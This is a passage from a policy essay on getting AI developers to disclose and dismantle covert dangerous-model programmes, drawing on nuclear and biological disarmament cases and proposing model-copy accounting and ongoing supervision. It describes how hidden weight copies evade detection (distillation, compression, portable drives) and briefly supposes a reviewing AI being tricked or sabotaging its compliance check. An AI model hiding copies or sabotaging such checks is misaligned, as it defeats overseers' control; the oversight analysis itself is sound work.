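The leaders of an AI company may worry more about losing to a competitor than about a fine. If so, part of b, the value they give up by stopping, is the advantage a rival would gain. Suppose this advantage accounts for $0.6 billion of the $1 billion in the example, and d is $1.2 billion. Stopping while the rival continues costs $2.2 billion, which is more than the $2 billion expected loss from discovery. If the rival stops too, the cost falls to $1.6 billion, and disclosure becomes the less expensive choice.

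Statements by leading developers in 2026 suggest that they take rivals into account. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators whatever others did. But he made limits on the speed of progress depend on coordination, first between companies in democratic countries and eventually between governments. He argued that coordination would give developers more time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

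OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a similar proposal on 22 November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that he wants developers to commit to common limits and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* complains that the company makes important safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow comparable standards. It says the company's September pause in training and evaluation came "at a real competitive cost".

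These statements show that both companies want their rivals bound by the same limits. They are weaker evidence that either company would refuse to stop unless its rivals were bound too, since both halted some work in 2026 without waiting for an agreement. Both would also gain from slowing their competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, and *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that pacing would protect established companies from newcomers. It is reasonable to suspect the companies' motives, but a company can want an advantage and also sincerely fear stopping alone.

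The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes how researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute modelled an AI race between two sides. Under some conditions, both sides would prefer to pause but each fears that the other will carry on. A credible promise to pause too could solve that problem. Under other conditions, the laggard would use the leader's pause to catch up, so its promise to pause would not be credible.

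A promise of restraint is also worth little if nobody can check it. Pachocki proposes to measure progress partly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. Lower is better, and on the logarithmic scale OpenAI uses, its models have improved from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8. OpenAI published figures that developers normally guard as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, and Pachocki acknowledged that they would help competitors. Publishing them despite this makes his concern more credible than a statement alone would.

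But he set no initial limit or date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes, and scores from different companies are hard to compare because the companies use different data. The measure also covers only the first stage of training. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite almost three years of progress between them. A team that secretly fine-tuned a copy of an existing model for weapons work could therefore stay within the common limit. Matching restraint by rivals might reassure leaders who are racing to build the strongest general model, but it would do much less to stop a small weapons project, whose owners may have no rival in mind.

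American antitrust law is another obstacle. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, argues that courts could treat an agreement between competitors to slow development as an illegal restriction of output or innovation, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. A government could avoid much of this problem by imposing the same stop on every developer, because the companies would then be obeying a rule rather than making a private agreement. The government would also have to announce the rule without revealing which company had confessed.

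### Secrets, liability and staff

A developer that discloses a covert programme may have to hand over code, training methods and data that rivals would like to copy. The overseer can limit this risk by examining the material on the company's premises, recording only what it needs, and punishing inspectors who leak. Confidentiality also protects the public when the details would help somebody make a weapon. But it must not cover the existence of the violation, or the company could use it to hide the programme from other overseers with a right to know.

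Liability is harder to limit because several parties can impose it. A regulator that waives its own fine may still be unable to stop a criminal prosecutor, a state attorney general, a foreign authority or a group of shareholders from punishing the company after it has complied, as Pauly describes for states. American law partly solves this problem for cartels. Under a 2004 act, a company that has received leniency and cooperates with its victims normally pays them only for the damage it caused, instead of the usual triple damages. A similar law for AI could reduce civil penalties while still letting people the programme injured recover their losses. Prosecutors should sign any agreement before the company hands over its evidence.

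Staff need their own assurances, because a company may negotiate a good settlement for itself and dismiss the engineers. Employees should be safe from prosecution if they followed instructions, did not know the company was lying to its overseer, and tell investigators the truth. Those who knew might receive the same protection if they came forward early. The agreement could also preserve employees' vested shares, cover their legal fees, and give foreign staff time to find another employer before their visas lapse.

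Staff of a state programme may need the asylum that Scher proposes. Only another country can credibly offer it, because staff have little reason to trust a promise from the government that ordered the secrecy.

An overseer should make all these offers before asking for a full confession. It could let a company's lawyer describe the violation without naming the client, then tell the lawyer the exact terms available. If the lawyer then names the company, the overseer could reserve the company's place as the first to report while the company gathers the evidence. American antitrust prosecutors use a similar system of "markers", which gives companies a reason to call early, when they know only part of what happened.

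### Does leniency reward wrongdoing?

People may reasonably object that a company should not be able to break the law, deceive its overseer and then avoid most of the punishment by confessing, when honest competitors bore the burden of obeying. Leniency could also encourage new violations, because managers could start a secret project planning to confess if discovery seemed close.

The size of d can answer part of this objection. Let g be the gain the company has already made from the programme and would be allowed to keep. To discourage such planning, disclosure must cost more than g. To make disclosure worthwhile for a company that has already broken the law, it must cost less than pF − b. The loss should therefore satisfy

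g < d < pF − b.

In the original example, pF − b is $1 billion, so the company has reason to confess only if the disclosure loss, d, is smaller than that. If the company had gained $0.3 billion, a disclosure loss of $0.5 billion would give it reason to confess and still leave it worse off than if it had never started. If it had gained $1.5 billion, d would have to be more than $1.5 billion to leave it worse off and less than $1 billion to give it reason to confess, which is impossible. The overseer would then have to confiscate some of the gain or make discovery more likely. Leniency should therefore reduce the punishment without letting the company keep the model, the data or the profits.

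Even when the incentives work, the moral objection remains that some guilty people will escape a punishment they deserve. That seems acceptable when the alternative is likely to be a dangerous model that stays hidden, but much harder to accept once the overseer has enough evidence to stop the programme. Full leniency should end at that point, as it does in the American cartel rules, although a smaller reduction in punishment might still be worth offering for help in finding copies of the model.

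Certain acts should be outside leniency altogether:

- using the capability in an attack, or knowingly giving it to somebody who intends one;
- threatening or retaliating against a person who tried to report the programme;
- destroying evidence after learning of an investigation;
- keeping a copy of the weights, or lying about how many copies exist;
- starting another covert programme after receiving leniency for the first.

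The exclusion for retaliation should apply to the individuals responsible, so that one vindictive manager can't take away everyone else's reason to confess.

The leader who ordered the work is a harder case. The cartel rules deny protection to a company that clearly led the scheme, but they are designed for schemes involving several companies, and a programme inside one developer involves only one. If stopping can lead only to a long prison sentence, the chief executive, who is best able to end the programme, also has the strongest reason to continue it. A reduced sentence, together with dismissal and a ban on running an AI company, would probably be a better offer than full immunity or no offer at all. The offer should depend on the leader handing over every copy of the model, because a single hidden copy could allow the programme to restart.

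## Dismantling a programme and proving nothing was left out

Once the people running a covert programme agree to stop, they have to declare to the overseer what they built and then dispose of it. Arms inspectors judge whether such a declaration is correct, meaning that everything in it is true, and complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out.

An inspector can check that each item in a declaration is correct. If a developer declares three copies of a model, the inspector can go to the three machines and look. No single check can show that the declaration is complete, because an undeclared copy could be on any other machine in the world. Inspectors therefore estimate how much the programme could have produced, using records that would have been hard to falsify, and compare the estimate with what its owners have handed over.

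### South Africa's bombs

South Africa began secret research on nuclear explosives in 1971, supposedly for mining, and its prime minister approved a small nuclear deterrent in 1974. The state's Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC) enriched the uranium at Pelindaba, near Pretoria. The state arms company, Armscor, built every weapon after the first. By November 1989, when the government decided to end the programme, it had six finished devices and the uranium core of a seventh.

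Tazaki and Kimura, in *Research on Factor Analysis and Technical Process for Achieving Denuclearization*, attribute South Africa's decision to give up its nuclear weapons mainly to the easing of the Cold War, which had made southern Africa safer. President F. W. de Klerk also wanted to end the country's isolation over apartheid. On 26 February 1990 he ordered Armscor, the state arms company, to dismantle the devices, melt down the highly enriched uranium and return it to the Atomic Energy Corporation.

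South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991. The last of the uranium went back to the AEC on 6 September, and an agreement allowing the IAEA to inspect all the country's nuclear material came into force ten days later. In its first inventory, South Africa listed a large stock of highly enriched uranium without mentioning that it came from bombs. The agreement did not require it to explain where the material came from, according to *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Kelley, 2023), an account by an American weapons engineer who took part in the later inspections.

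The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported "no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete. IAEA inspectors had visited Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari desert, where they saw a metal shed and found no sign of nuclear testing. Nobody had tested a bomb there, but South Africa had dug two nuclear test shafts at the site in the 1970s.

On 24 March 1993 de Klerk told South Africa's parliament about the country's nuclear bombs. Officials had spent the previous week destroying most of the programme's documents. South Africa then invited the IAEA to go wherever it liked, but no inspector ever saw an intact weapon. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes what was left: brief handwritten lists of dismantled parts, log books recording how Armscor had built each device, and some damaged components whose serial numbers matched the books. Nobody had recorded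 the dismantling of the first device or the experimental ones. Staff had also not tracked the natural and depleted uranium used in experiments, because they considered it ordinary metal.

### Counting the uranium

The inspectors had much better evidence about the enriched uranium. An enrichment plant separates uranium into a part with more of the isotope uranium-235 and a part with less. It creates none of the isotope, so the amounts going in and coming out must balance:

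F × f = P × p + W × w + losses.

F, P and W are the weights of the feed, the enriched product and the depleted waste, and f, p and w are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. If the plant's owners have hidden some of the product, the right side will be too small.

Suppose a plant processes 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which contains about 711 kilograms of uranium-235, and almost all the weight ends up as waste. If the waste contains 0.375 per cent uranium-235 but inspectors believe it contains 0.400 per cent, they will overlook about 25 kilograms of the isotope. The IAEA treats that amount, in highly enriched form, as roughly enough for a bomb. South Africa's pilot plant had measured its valuable product carefully but its waste poorly, and in 1992 inspectors could not make its uranium accounts balance.

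IAEA inspectors also calculated how much enriched uranium the plant could have produced. They examined thousands of records showing which sections had been running, what went in and out, and how much electricity the plant had used since 1980. Technical reports on unusual chemical losses helped explain the gap between the calculated output and the declared stock. Anyone hiding a few months of production would have had to alter all these records consistently. By September 1993 the IAEA had narrowed the gap until ordinary measurement errors could explain it, and concluded that the declared stock matched what the plant could have made. It also found that all the enriched uranium Armscor had received had been returned to the AEC.

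Luckily for the inspectors, many of South Africa's records went back to the mid-1970s, although the agreement required it to keep them for only five years. The government had kept its electricity figures even though it had just destroyed its bomb designs.

This is good evidence that South Africa kept no secret bomb, because a hidden bomb would need enriched uranium and none seemed to be missing. It is weaker evidence about designs, components and know-how, which don't show up in a uranium balance. South Africa also barred inspectors from asking about two subjects, the programme's foreign suppliers and the military systems for delivering the bombs. Kelley considers these limits reasonable and says they did not stop the inspectors from resolving the case. Exempting an AI developer's partners in the same way would be a serious mistake, since a partner might hold a copy of the model.

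The main inquiry took about six months, but it was 2010 before the IAEA formally concluded that all nuclear material in South Africa was in peaceful use. By then the agency had lost most of its files on the visits. According to Kelley, they disappeared in the late 1990s, and when some turned up in 2008, the agency shredded them. Anyone who questions the result today has to rely largely on summaries.

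### Iraq's missing proof

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was supposed to declare its banned weapons, let inspectors verify the declaration, and destroy them under international supervision. Instead, it hid many of the weapons and secretly destroyed them that summer. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research group, Iraq hid two-thirds of its operational missiles, more than half its chemical weapons and all its biological ones.

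In March 1992 Iraq admitted that it had destroyed missiles and chemical weapons in this way, but did not admit destroying its biological weapons. It said it had not kept full records of the destruction. Inspectors dug up fragments where Iraq said it had blown up or buried the weapons. Such fragments can show that a missile was destroyed, but not that no others remain.

Iraq's anthrax was even harder to account for, because Iraq said it had poured the liquid onto the ground. In early 2003 it offered to measure the traces in the soil. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, told the Security Council that even if this worked, the inspectors would still have to establish how much anthrax Iraq had made. They had only rough estimates, based partly on imports of growth medium. The Arms Control Association recounts that an earlier UN team could not set a baseline for the biological programme because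 Iraq's declarations were so poor.

*Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a working paper by UNMOVIC, Blix's commission, still listed open questions on 6 March 2003, nearly 12 years after Iraq destroyed its weapons. The invasion began two weeks later, and no stocks were found. Iraq had told the truth about destroying the weapons, but it had got rid of the evidence and had lied too often to be believed.

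South Africa had also destroyed its weapons before inspectors arrived. It was better able than Iraq to show that nothing was left out because the uranium still existed, the production records had survived, and the inspectors found its statements about the weapons to be true as far as they could check. The Iraqi case also shows that inspectors can supervise destruction effectively when they are told about a programme before it is destroyed. UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) says inspectors successfully oversaw the destruction of the chemical, biological and missile programmes that Iraq declared.

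Inspectors can destroy evidence too. The nuclear team in Iraq feared that its mission might end within months, so it hurried to destroy equipment. Kelley, one of its deputy leaders, regrets that it destroyed centrifuge rotors before anybody studied how the designs had developed. The team's fear was reasonable, but spending a day photographing and measuring the rotors first would have delayed the work very little.

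### Project Coast

South Africa ended another secret programme at about the same time as its nuclear one, without inviting international inspectors. The military had begun Project Coast in 1981 to develop chemical and biological weapons, under an army doctor named Wouter Basson. It worked through front companies, mainly Delta G Scientific, which made chemicals, and Roodeplaat Research Laboratories, which worked on germs and poisons.

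The government shut the project down in the early 1990s. The military said it had dumped the remaining drugs and chemicals at sea in January 1993. It was also supposed to have copied the technical records onto optical discs and destroyed the paper.

In January 1997 police arrested Basson for allegedly selling ecstasy, a drug that Delta G had made in bulk. Investigators then found trunks of Project Coast documents at an associate's home. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which examined abuses under apartheid, used such documents in public hearings in 1998. One list from Roodeplaat included cigarettes contaminated with anthrax. A court acquitted Basson of all charges in 2002. That year Daan Goosen, a former head of Roodeplaat, offered the United States some of the programme's bacteria, which had remained in private hands.

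Front companies made the project much harder to close completely because they spread its papers, materials and staff among private firms and homes, where an order from the defence ministry might not reach them. Bacteria are more like model weights than uranium is, because a scientist can regrow a whole collection from a few frozen cells, and taking those cells leaves the original intact. Comparing inputs with outputs would therefore not have revealed Goosen's collection.

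### Closing down a programme at an AI developer

Tazaki and Kimura conclude from the South African case that verification should happen alongside dismantling. For an AI developer, this means bringing in outsiders before anybody deletes a file.

The developer first stops the programme's training runs and stops running its models. It also cuts off access for the staff, their AI agents and any automatic backup jobs, which would otherwise go on making copies. It should leave the machines switched on at this stage, because some evidence may exist only in their memory.

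Next, the outsiders copy the logs of logins, file transfers and training jobs to storage that the developer cannot alter. The developer waits for this to finish before listing every copy of the weights, together with the training data, the code and any models derived from the original. The list may be long, because developers regularly save the weights during training in case a machine fails, and more copies may be in backups, on servers and on engineers' own computers.

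Investigators can find exact copies of a model with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. But changing a single number changes the hash, so this won't find a copy that somebody has compressed or trained further. They can look for those by comparing the weights directly, since a model with a little extra training usually stays close to the original. Neither method will find a model trained to imitate the original's answers, a technique called distillation, because the two may have no weights in common. Investigators would have to find a distilled model through records of its training data or from someone who knew about it.

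Every copy then needs a record of who made it and where it went. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. Someone could send it out of the building in under three minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. A transfer that large should stand out in the network logs, but those logs would miss a copy carried out on a portable drive.

Interviews can fill some of these gaps, and they also help to estimate how many copies are still missing. Investigators should ask staff to name all the copies they know of before showing them the list from the logs. Suppose the logs reveal 12 copies and the staff name 10, of which 8 are also in the logs. The logs contain 80 per cent of the copies that the staff named. If they contain the same share of all copies, the total is

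12 ÷ 0.8 = 15.

The two lists together contain 14 different copies, so about one is probably missing. This method, which biologists use to count fish, assumes that the two lists are independent, but people will also lie about a copy that somebody deliberately kept out of the logs. The true number could therefore be higher, so the estimate is better evidence that a search is unfinished than that it is complete.

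### Destroy it or lock it away?

Destroying a dangerous model prevents anyone from stealing or misusing that copy. Keeping it under seal preserves evidence for a trial and helps investigators recognise related models they find later. Inspectors have both destroyed and kept nuclear material and documents. South Africa kept hundreds of kilograms of weapons-usable uranium under IAEA inspection. In Libya, inspectors found drawings of a nuclear bomb, which the IAEA refused to hold because it could not store them securely. Kelley says they went to secure sites in Britain and the United States.

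After its visit to South Africa in April 1993, the IAEA team recommended destroying the remaining sensitive drawings and components. It wanted the archive records kept for another three months in case questions arose, then destroyed too. Kelley's first lesson from the three countries is to destroy no evidence before a thorough analysis is possible. Three months looks short because the agency didn't close the case until 2010, although keeping bomb designs is dangerous.

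For AI, the best compromise is probably to seal one encrypted copy of each dangerous model until the investigation and any trial are over, and destroy all other copies. The overseer could split the decryption key among five institutions so that any three of them, but no fewer, could open the file. The logs, hashes and inspectors' notes are much less dangerous, and the overseer should keep them for decades. It might also keep a random thousandth of each model's weights. That would be too little to run the model, but it might be enough to recognise an undisguised copy.

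Outside witnesses should watch the erasure and choose which machines to examine. They can also test whether a drive still holds the model by filling the drive with random data and then reading all of it back. Random data cannot be compressed, so a drive that returns every byte has no room left for the model. The test works only if the witnesses know the drive's true capacity and have disconnected it from other storage. It cannot rule out copies on other drives, such as one kept at somebody's home.

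### What deletion cannot prove

If someone had removed enriched uranium from South Africa's stock, there would have been less to count. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, and a person who controls the computer may be able to erase any record of it. An AI developer therefore has no equivalent of the uranium balance. Compute accounting may show that a training run took place, but it can't show how many copies of the resulting model exist.

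Deleting a model may also achieve less than it seems to. In South Africa, the IAEA team counted a component as destroyed if, among other things, rebuilding it from the remains would be no faster or cheaper than starting again. That standard is hard to meet for a machined bomb part but easy for a fine-tuned model, because starting again can take so little time and money. In the earlier example, training a model on virology papers took just over five hours on eight H100s. Developers who kept the papers, the code and the original model could recreate the deleted model in an afternoon.

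The data may be more important to destroy, especially if the team spent months producing or collecting it. But people will still remember which methods worked. Tazaki and Kimura say that disarmament also needs some way to stop experts' knowledge from spreading. Paid civilian work may keep some experts from selling what they know.

### The next best evidence

Since nobody can prove that every copy is gone, an overseer has to look for evidence that would probably be different if a copy remained. The best evidence is agreement between records that different people keep. If a developer's network log, a partner's cloud bill and an engineer's account all show the same two transfers, a third transfer is less likely, because someone would have had to hide it in all three places.

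Sworn statements are weaker, but they take little effort to collect. Each person who had access would state how many copies they made, when, and what happened to them. A general assurance that "the company has complied" is much less useful, because it gives investigators no detail to check. If a copy surfaces later, prosecutors can charge anyone who knowingly left it out with lying under oath. People forget files, so the overseer should allow a few weeks for corrections without penalty.

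An overseer can also try to control the chips needed to use the model. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep weights inside a data centre and monitoring that centre closely. They also propose limiting how much data a group of chips can exchange with the outside, so that the chips can run a model that answers questions in text but can't be used in a large training run spread over several sites. Such a limit would also slow theft of the weights. At one megabyte a second, copying the 200-gigabyte model would take more than two days.

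These controls do much less once a copy of the model has escaped. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so three can hold the model, or one if somebody compresses it to half a byte per parameter. The verification methods Baker and colleagues describe are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months. They might stop someone from running a stolen model as a service for many users or using it to train a much larger one, but a small group that wanted the model's help in making a pathogen would need only one server.

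### One model becomes three

Suppose a developer confesses to training model A, an undeclared copy of its main model with extra training on virology. It declares two copies of A, one on the training cluster and one in a backup. Inspectors hash both copies, and the hashes match the final version in the training log, so the declaration is correct.

But the network log shows that 200 gigabytes went to a biotechnology firm that partners with the developer on 3 March. The firm's cloud provider recorded the same file arriving. The provider's job logs show that the firm produced model B by training A further on its own laboratory results. An engineer at the developer had also used A to write two million answers to laboratory questions, then trained a smaller model, C, on them for a declared product.

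| What exists | How investigators find it | What they do | What they still can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, two copies at the developer | Declaration, confirmed by hashes | Seal one copy, erase the other | A copy on a portable drive |
| A, one copy at the partner | Network log and cloud provider's records | Erase it before witnesses | Copies on the partner's own computers |
| B, at the partner | Job logs, and weights close to A's | Test it, then erase it with its training data | Further models trained from B |
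| C, at the developer | Records of its training data | Withdraw it, erase it and A's answers, and retrain without them | Other models trained on the same answers |

The developer's declaration was accurate but left out three of the five model files. If the developer had deleted A on the day it confessed, the inspectors would have had no weights to compare with B and would have had to rely on the job logs of a partner that had its own reasons to hide them.

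C is the hardest to deal with, because customers are using it for a legitimate purpose and it may have learned nothing dangerous. The overseer could test it and leave it in use if it performs no better on weapons-related questions than a similar model trained without A's answers. But tests can miss hidden abilities, so withdrawing it is safer, and retraining a small model is fairly cheap.

Suppose the inspectors are 95 per cent confident that they have found every copy and derived model at the developer, but only 80 per cent confident at the partner, which kept no logs on its own computers for the first 17 days. If missing something at one site is independent of missing something at the other, the chance that they have found everything is 0.95 × 0.80, or 76 per cent. A second partner, also searched with 80 per cent confidence, would lower that to 61 per cent.

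They should therefore state in their finding that they confirmed the erasure of four model files, sealed the fifth, and found no mention of any others in the surviving records or sworn statements. They should add that they could not rule out that a copy was made at the partner between 3 and 20 March.

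## Preventing a restart

An overseer who cannot rule out a hidden copy of a model has to keep watching the developer after the programme closes. The United States found this hard with Taiwan, whose government gave up secret nuclear weapons work in 1977, resumed it, and had to give it up again in 1988.

### Taiwan's two endings

Taiwan began preparing to build a nuclear bomb after China tested one in 1964. Its Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER) was officially civilian, but according to the Federation of American Scientists, it shared a site and security perimeter with the defence ministry's Chungshan Institute. In 1973 INER started up a Canadian reactor of the type India used for its 1974 test. It still needed reprocessing technology to extract plutonium from the used fuel.

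After American diplomats confronted Taiwan with evidence that INER was trying to acquire reprocessing technology, Taiwan promised in September 1976 that it would "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing" (Burr, *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, 2007). Within four months the State Department learned that INER was talking to a Dutch company about reprocessing.

American experts inspected INER, Taiwan's nuclear research institute, in January 1977. Soon afterwards an official, probably an IAEA inspector, told them that the agency was not monitoring one exit from the reactor's fuel pond. The United States then demanded more than a promise, and under a secret agreement that spring Taiwan suspended the reactor, closed a laboratory that could have produced small amounts of plutonium, and promised to end work on enrichment and other routes to weapons material.

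The U.S. State Department's *The Taiwan Research Reactor* (1977), a message to its embassy that December, set terms for restarting the reactor. IAEA inspectors would measure the used fuel and seal it in storage, Taiwan would switch to a fuel less suited to weapons if this proved practical, and American officials would keep "unlimited access" to all of Taiwan's nuclear facilities.

Nine months later the Americans protested again, this time about research on lasers that could enrich uranium. In the U.S. State Department's *Follow-up to Nuclear Team Visit* (1978), officials accepted that Taiwan had not deliberately evaded the agreement. But they complained that a laboratory designed to make plutonium metal had still not been converted after 15 months, and warned that another such case could end American nuclear exports. They also told the government to make sure its scientists knew about the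 agreement, which the scientists had to be aware of before they could follow it or report a breach.

Some weapons work needed no plutonium. After returning from the United States in 1977, the army officer Chang Hsien-yi led the writing of computer programs at INER to simulate nuclear explosions, according to Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*. In 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun ordered INER to become able to produce weapons within three to six months, according to *Taiwan’s Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, the Institute for Science and International Security's summary of a book by David Albright and Andrea Stricker. Taiwan was also secretly building a plant to separate plutonium.

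Chang had become a CIA informant in 1984. Every few months he met an American officer at a safe house in Taipei, answered questions about INER's projects and supplied photographs of documents. In January 1988 the CIA took him and his family to the United States. President Chiang Ching-kuo died that month, and the Reagan administration pressed his successor, Lee Teng-hui, to end the programme. Taiwan shut the reactor, gave up the heavy water the reactor needed, and filled the plutonium plant with 50 truckloads of concrete. By late 1988 the United States had no significant concerns left, according to *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (Farley, 2019).

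American officials had promises, threats and inspection rights in both 1977 and 1988. In 1988 they also had Chang's evidence, which Taiwan could not deny, and a new Taiwanese president to deal with. Taiwan lost the reactor that year. In 1977 it had only suspended the reactor's operation, and diplomats were still discussing the promised change of fuel in December 1987, judging by the titles of records in the National Archives' *ISCAP Decisions Table 2014* (2014). The Americans had unlimited access, but they learned of the plutonium plant from Chang, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988).

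These changes came so close together that nobody can say which mattered most. Albright and Stricker think Taiwan is unlikely to revive the programme, because the reactor has closed and many of the people have gone. They say Taiwan could still rebuild it within several years.

Closing the reactor has no good equivalent at an AI developer. The company needs its chips and its main model for legitimate business, and it could repeat the virology fine-tuning in the earlier example with very little computing power. A developer that has confessed could therefore start again whenever supervision weakens, as Taiwan could after 1977.

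### Supervising a known developer

Scher's catalogue lists 28 mechanisms for verifying limits on AI research. He wrote it for an international halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes this halt, under which governments would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²² FLOP.

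Scher's methods for watching declared organisations carry over fairly well to a single firm under supervision, if they are adjusted for two differences. The firm would still be free to improve its models, so its overseer has to check whether the firm has declared the work and whether the work builds a capability that the settlement forbids. The overseer would also see only the firm's own chips, whereas the halt would cover nearly all the large clusters in the world.

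One safeguard is to station full-time inspectors inside the company, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. At an AI developer, they could notice things that aren't recorded in any log, such as a team that has moved behind a locked door. They would work for the overseer, unlike the evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI now choose for themselves. Six inspectors at $500,000 each would cost $3 million a year, which a large developer could easily afford. But few people have the skills, and developers want to hire them too.

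Resident inspectors may come to sympathise with the company, and they can miss what it hides. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, leaking acid ate a hole the size of a football into the reactor's steel lid, leaving less than a centimetre of lining. The NRC had inspectors at the plant, but it was workers who found the hole, in March 2002. The operator later admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC to keep the plant running, and paid $28 million.

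In 1976, Taiwan offered to host resident American scientists. Burr recounts that the American ambassador preferred periodic visits, partly because having residents there might imply dissatisfaction with the IAEA. Resident scientists might have found the plutonium plant sooner, or the Taiwanese might have kept them away from it.

A cheaper method is to make the company keep records of its meetings, code changes and computing jobs, and produce them on request. The main costs are storage and the time engineers spend answering questions. Suppose a hidden programme runs 20 jobs in a year and inspectors examine a random 5 per cent of all jobs. The chance that they pick at least one of the 20 is

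1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 per cent.

If they recognise a disguised job only half the time, the chance of catching one falls to 40 per cent. Scher thinks companies would accept record-keeping more readily than resident auditors, but he considers it weaker evidence. A team can also leave its real work out of the records.

Before a large training run, the company could submit its code and plans for approval. Reviewers would see what the run was for and whether it would produce an undeclared model. Scher notes that requiring companies to register research in advance also makes violations harder to excuse, because skipping registration is itself a flagrant breach. Reviews would delay training, though software could do some of the checking. A dishonest company might submit one program and run another, so inspectors would need to compare the hash of the approved code with that of the code on the chips.

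The amount of training compute is a poor trigger for such a review. The virology fine-tuning used 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/170 of the lower threshold in the proposed halt. A supervised firm should need approval to train any capable model on weapons-related data, however little compute the training uses.

That would produce far more jobs than people could review. Scher suggests that an AI read all of a company's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only possible violations, so that inspectors see nothing else. The AI could find an undeclared project that nobody had mentioned to a resident. But the same program can train a model on virology papers or cookery books, so a tool that read only code would miss the fine-tuning. It would also need to see the data, and methods for proving which data trained a model need more research.

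Such a tool might be fairly cheap to run but not to make reliable. Somebody could trick the reviewing model, or the model could sabotage the check, and outsiders would have to confirm that the model had read everything. Scher still expects automated checks to be the best way to monitor declared organisations.

Scher proposes signed compliance statements, which would cost almost nothing. His precedent is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which chief executives and finance chiefs certify their company's accounts and face criminal penalties for lying. The statements would reveal little unless somebody refused to sign or confessed, and he concedes they would not work against a highly competent adversary. A company could also choose signatories who know nothing about a secret programme. The overseer should therefore pick the signatories, and include whoever runs the job scheduler and whoever controls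 access to the weights.

### Corporate monitors

American courts and prosecutors already place outsiders, called corporate monitors, in companies that have broken the law. A monitor is usually a lawyer with a small staff. The company pays the monitor, but the monitor is independent of it and reports to prosecutors or the court. Monitors read documents, interview employees, test the company's controls and recommend changes. They normally cannot punish anyone or force former employees to talk.

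Most monitors come from settlements, and terms of two or three years are common. Volkswagen accepted a monitor for three years after its emissions fraud. Judges can also impose monitors, as one did on Apple in 2013 after finding that it had conspired to raise e-book prices. Apple objected to the monitor's fees and to his requests to interview executives, and was still appealing the appointment in 2015.

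There is little good evidence on whether monitors prevent repeat offences. In October 2021 Lisa Monaco, then the US deputy attorney general, said that between 10 and 20 per cent of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the Justice Department before. Her figure doesn't measure how often companies reoffend after settling, and it combines companies that had monitors with those that didn't. Comparing the two groups would be difficult because prosecutors tend to require monitors at the companies they trust least.

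The telecoms company Ericsson accepted a monitor in 2019 as part of a settlement over bribery. Despite having the monitor, it broke the settlement by failing to give prosecutors all the evidence it had promised, and in 2023 it agreed to plead guilty as a result.

The usual three-year term also looks too short for a dangerous capability. Supervision that began in April 1977 would have ended five years before General Hau's order. A monitor at an AI developer would need a longer term, a staff of engineers as well as lawyers, and explicit authority to search for undeclared work.

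### When AI systems do the research

Resident inspectors and monitors learn a great deal from employees, and they will learn less as AI systems take over research. The leak-rate model suggests that small teams are unlikely to leak, and they also leave inspectors fewer people to interview. Employees who sign a compliance statement may then believe it is true even if it is false. Scher points out that a secret project today needs both experts and computing, but may eventually need only computing. Recruitment and payroll records would then reveal little about it.

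AI agents leave other evidence, because much of their work is reading and writing text. An overseer could require the company to record every instruction, tool use and answer, and have software search the records for forbidden research. Scher notes that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

This works only on chips the overseer can see. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so a copy on a private server could do research without leaving any record at the company. Users may also disguise forbidden work as something harmless. Scher considers restricting chips to approved models, but the closest precedent is copy protection on films and software, which has often failed.

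Controlling the weights becomes more important as a supervised developer's models improve. A few people who leave with a model that can do research might restart the programme without hiring anyone. The settlement should require two people, one of whom works for the overseer, to approve every copy of such a model.

### Privacy, trade secrets and politics

Hundreds of engineers who did nothing wrong might have their work monitored because of what 50 colleagues did. The overseer can limit the intrusion by monitoring only work devices, having software screen the data first, and recording each time an inspector reads somebody's messages. It should delete personal material within months, even if it keeps the job logs for decades.

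Trade secrets are also at risk. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information and costs to industry among the drawbacks of their proposal. Besides examining material only on the company's premises, inspectors could agree not to join a competitor for two years. This would make recruiting them harder, so the overseer would probably have to pay them more.

Political misuse is harder to prevent. Scher warns that bad actors could use verification tools for repression or to suppress legitimate research. A government could use an inspector to look for damaging information about a company that had criticised it, or to read the conversations of political opponents who use the company's chatbot. A court should name the forbidden capabilities, approve any extension, and hear the company's complaints. Inspectors should need a separate warrant to read customers' conversations. These safeguards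 would work against an overzealous agency but not against a government that controls the courts.

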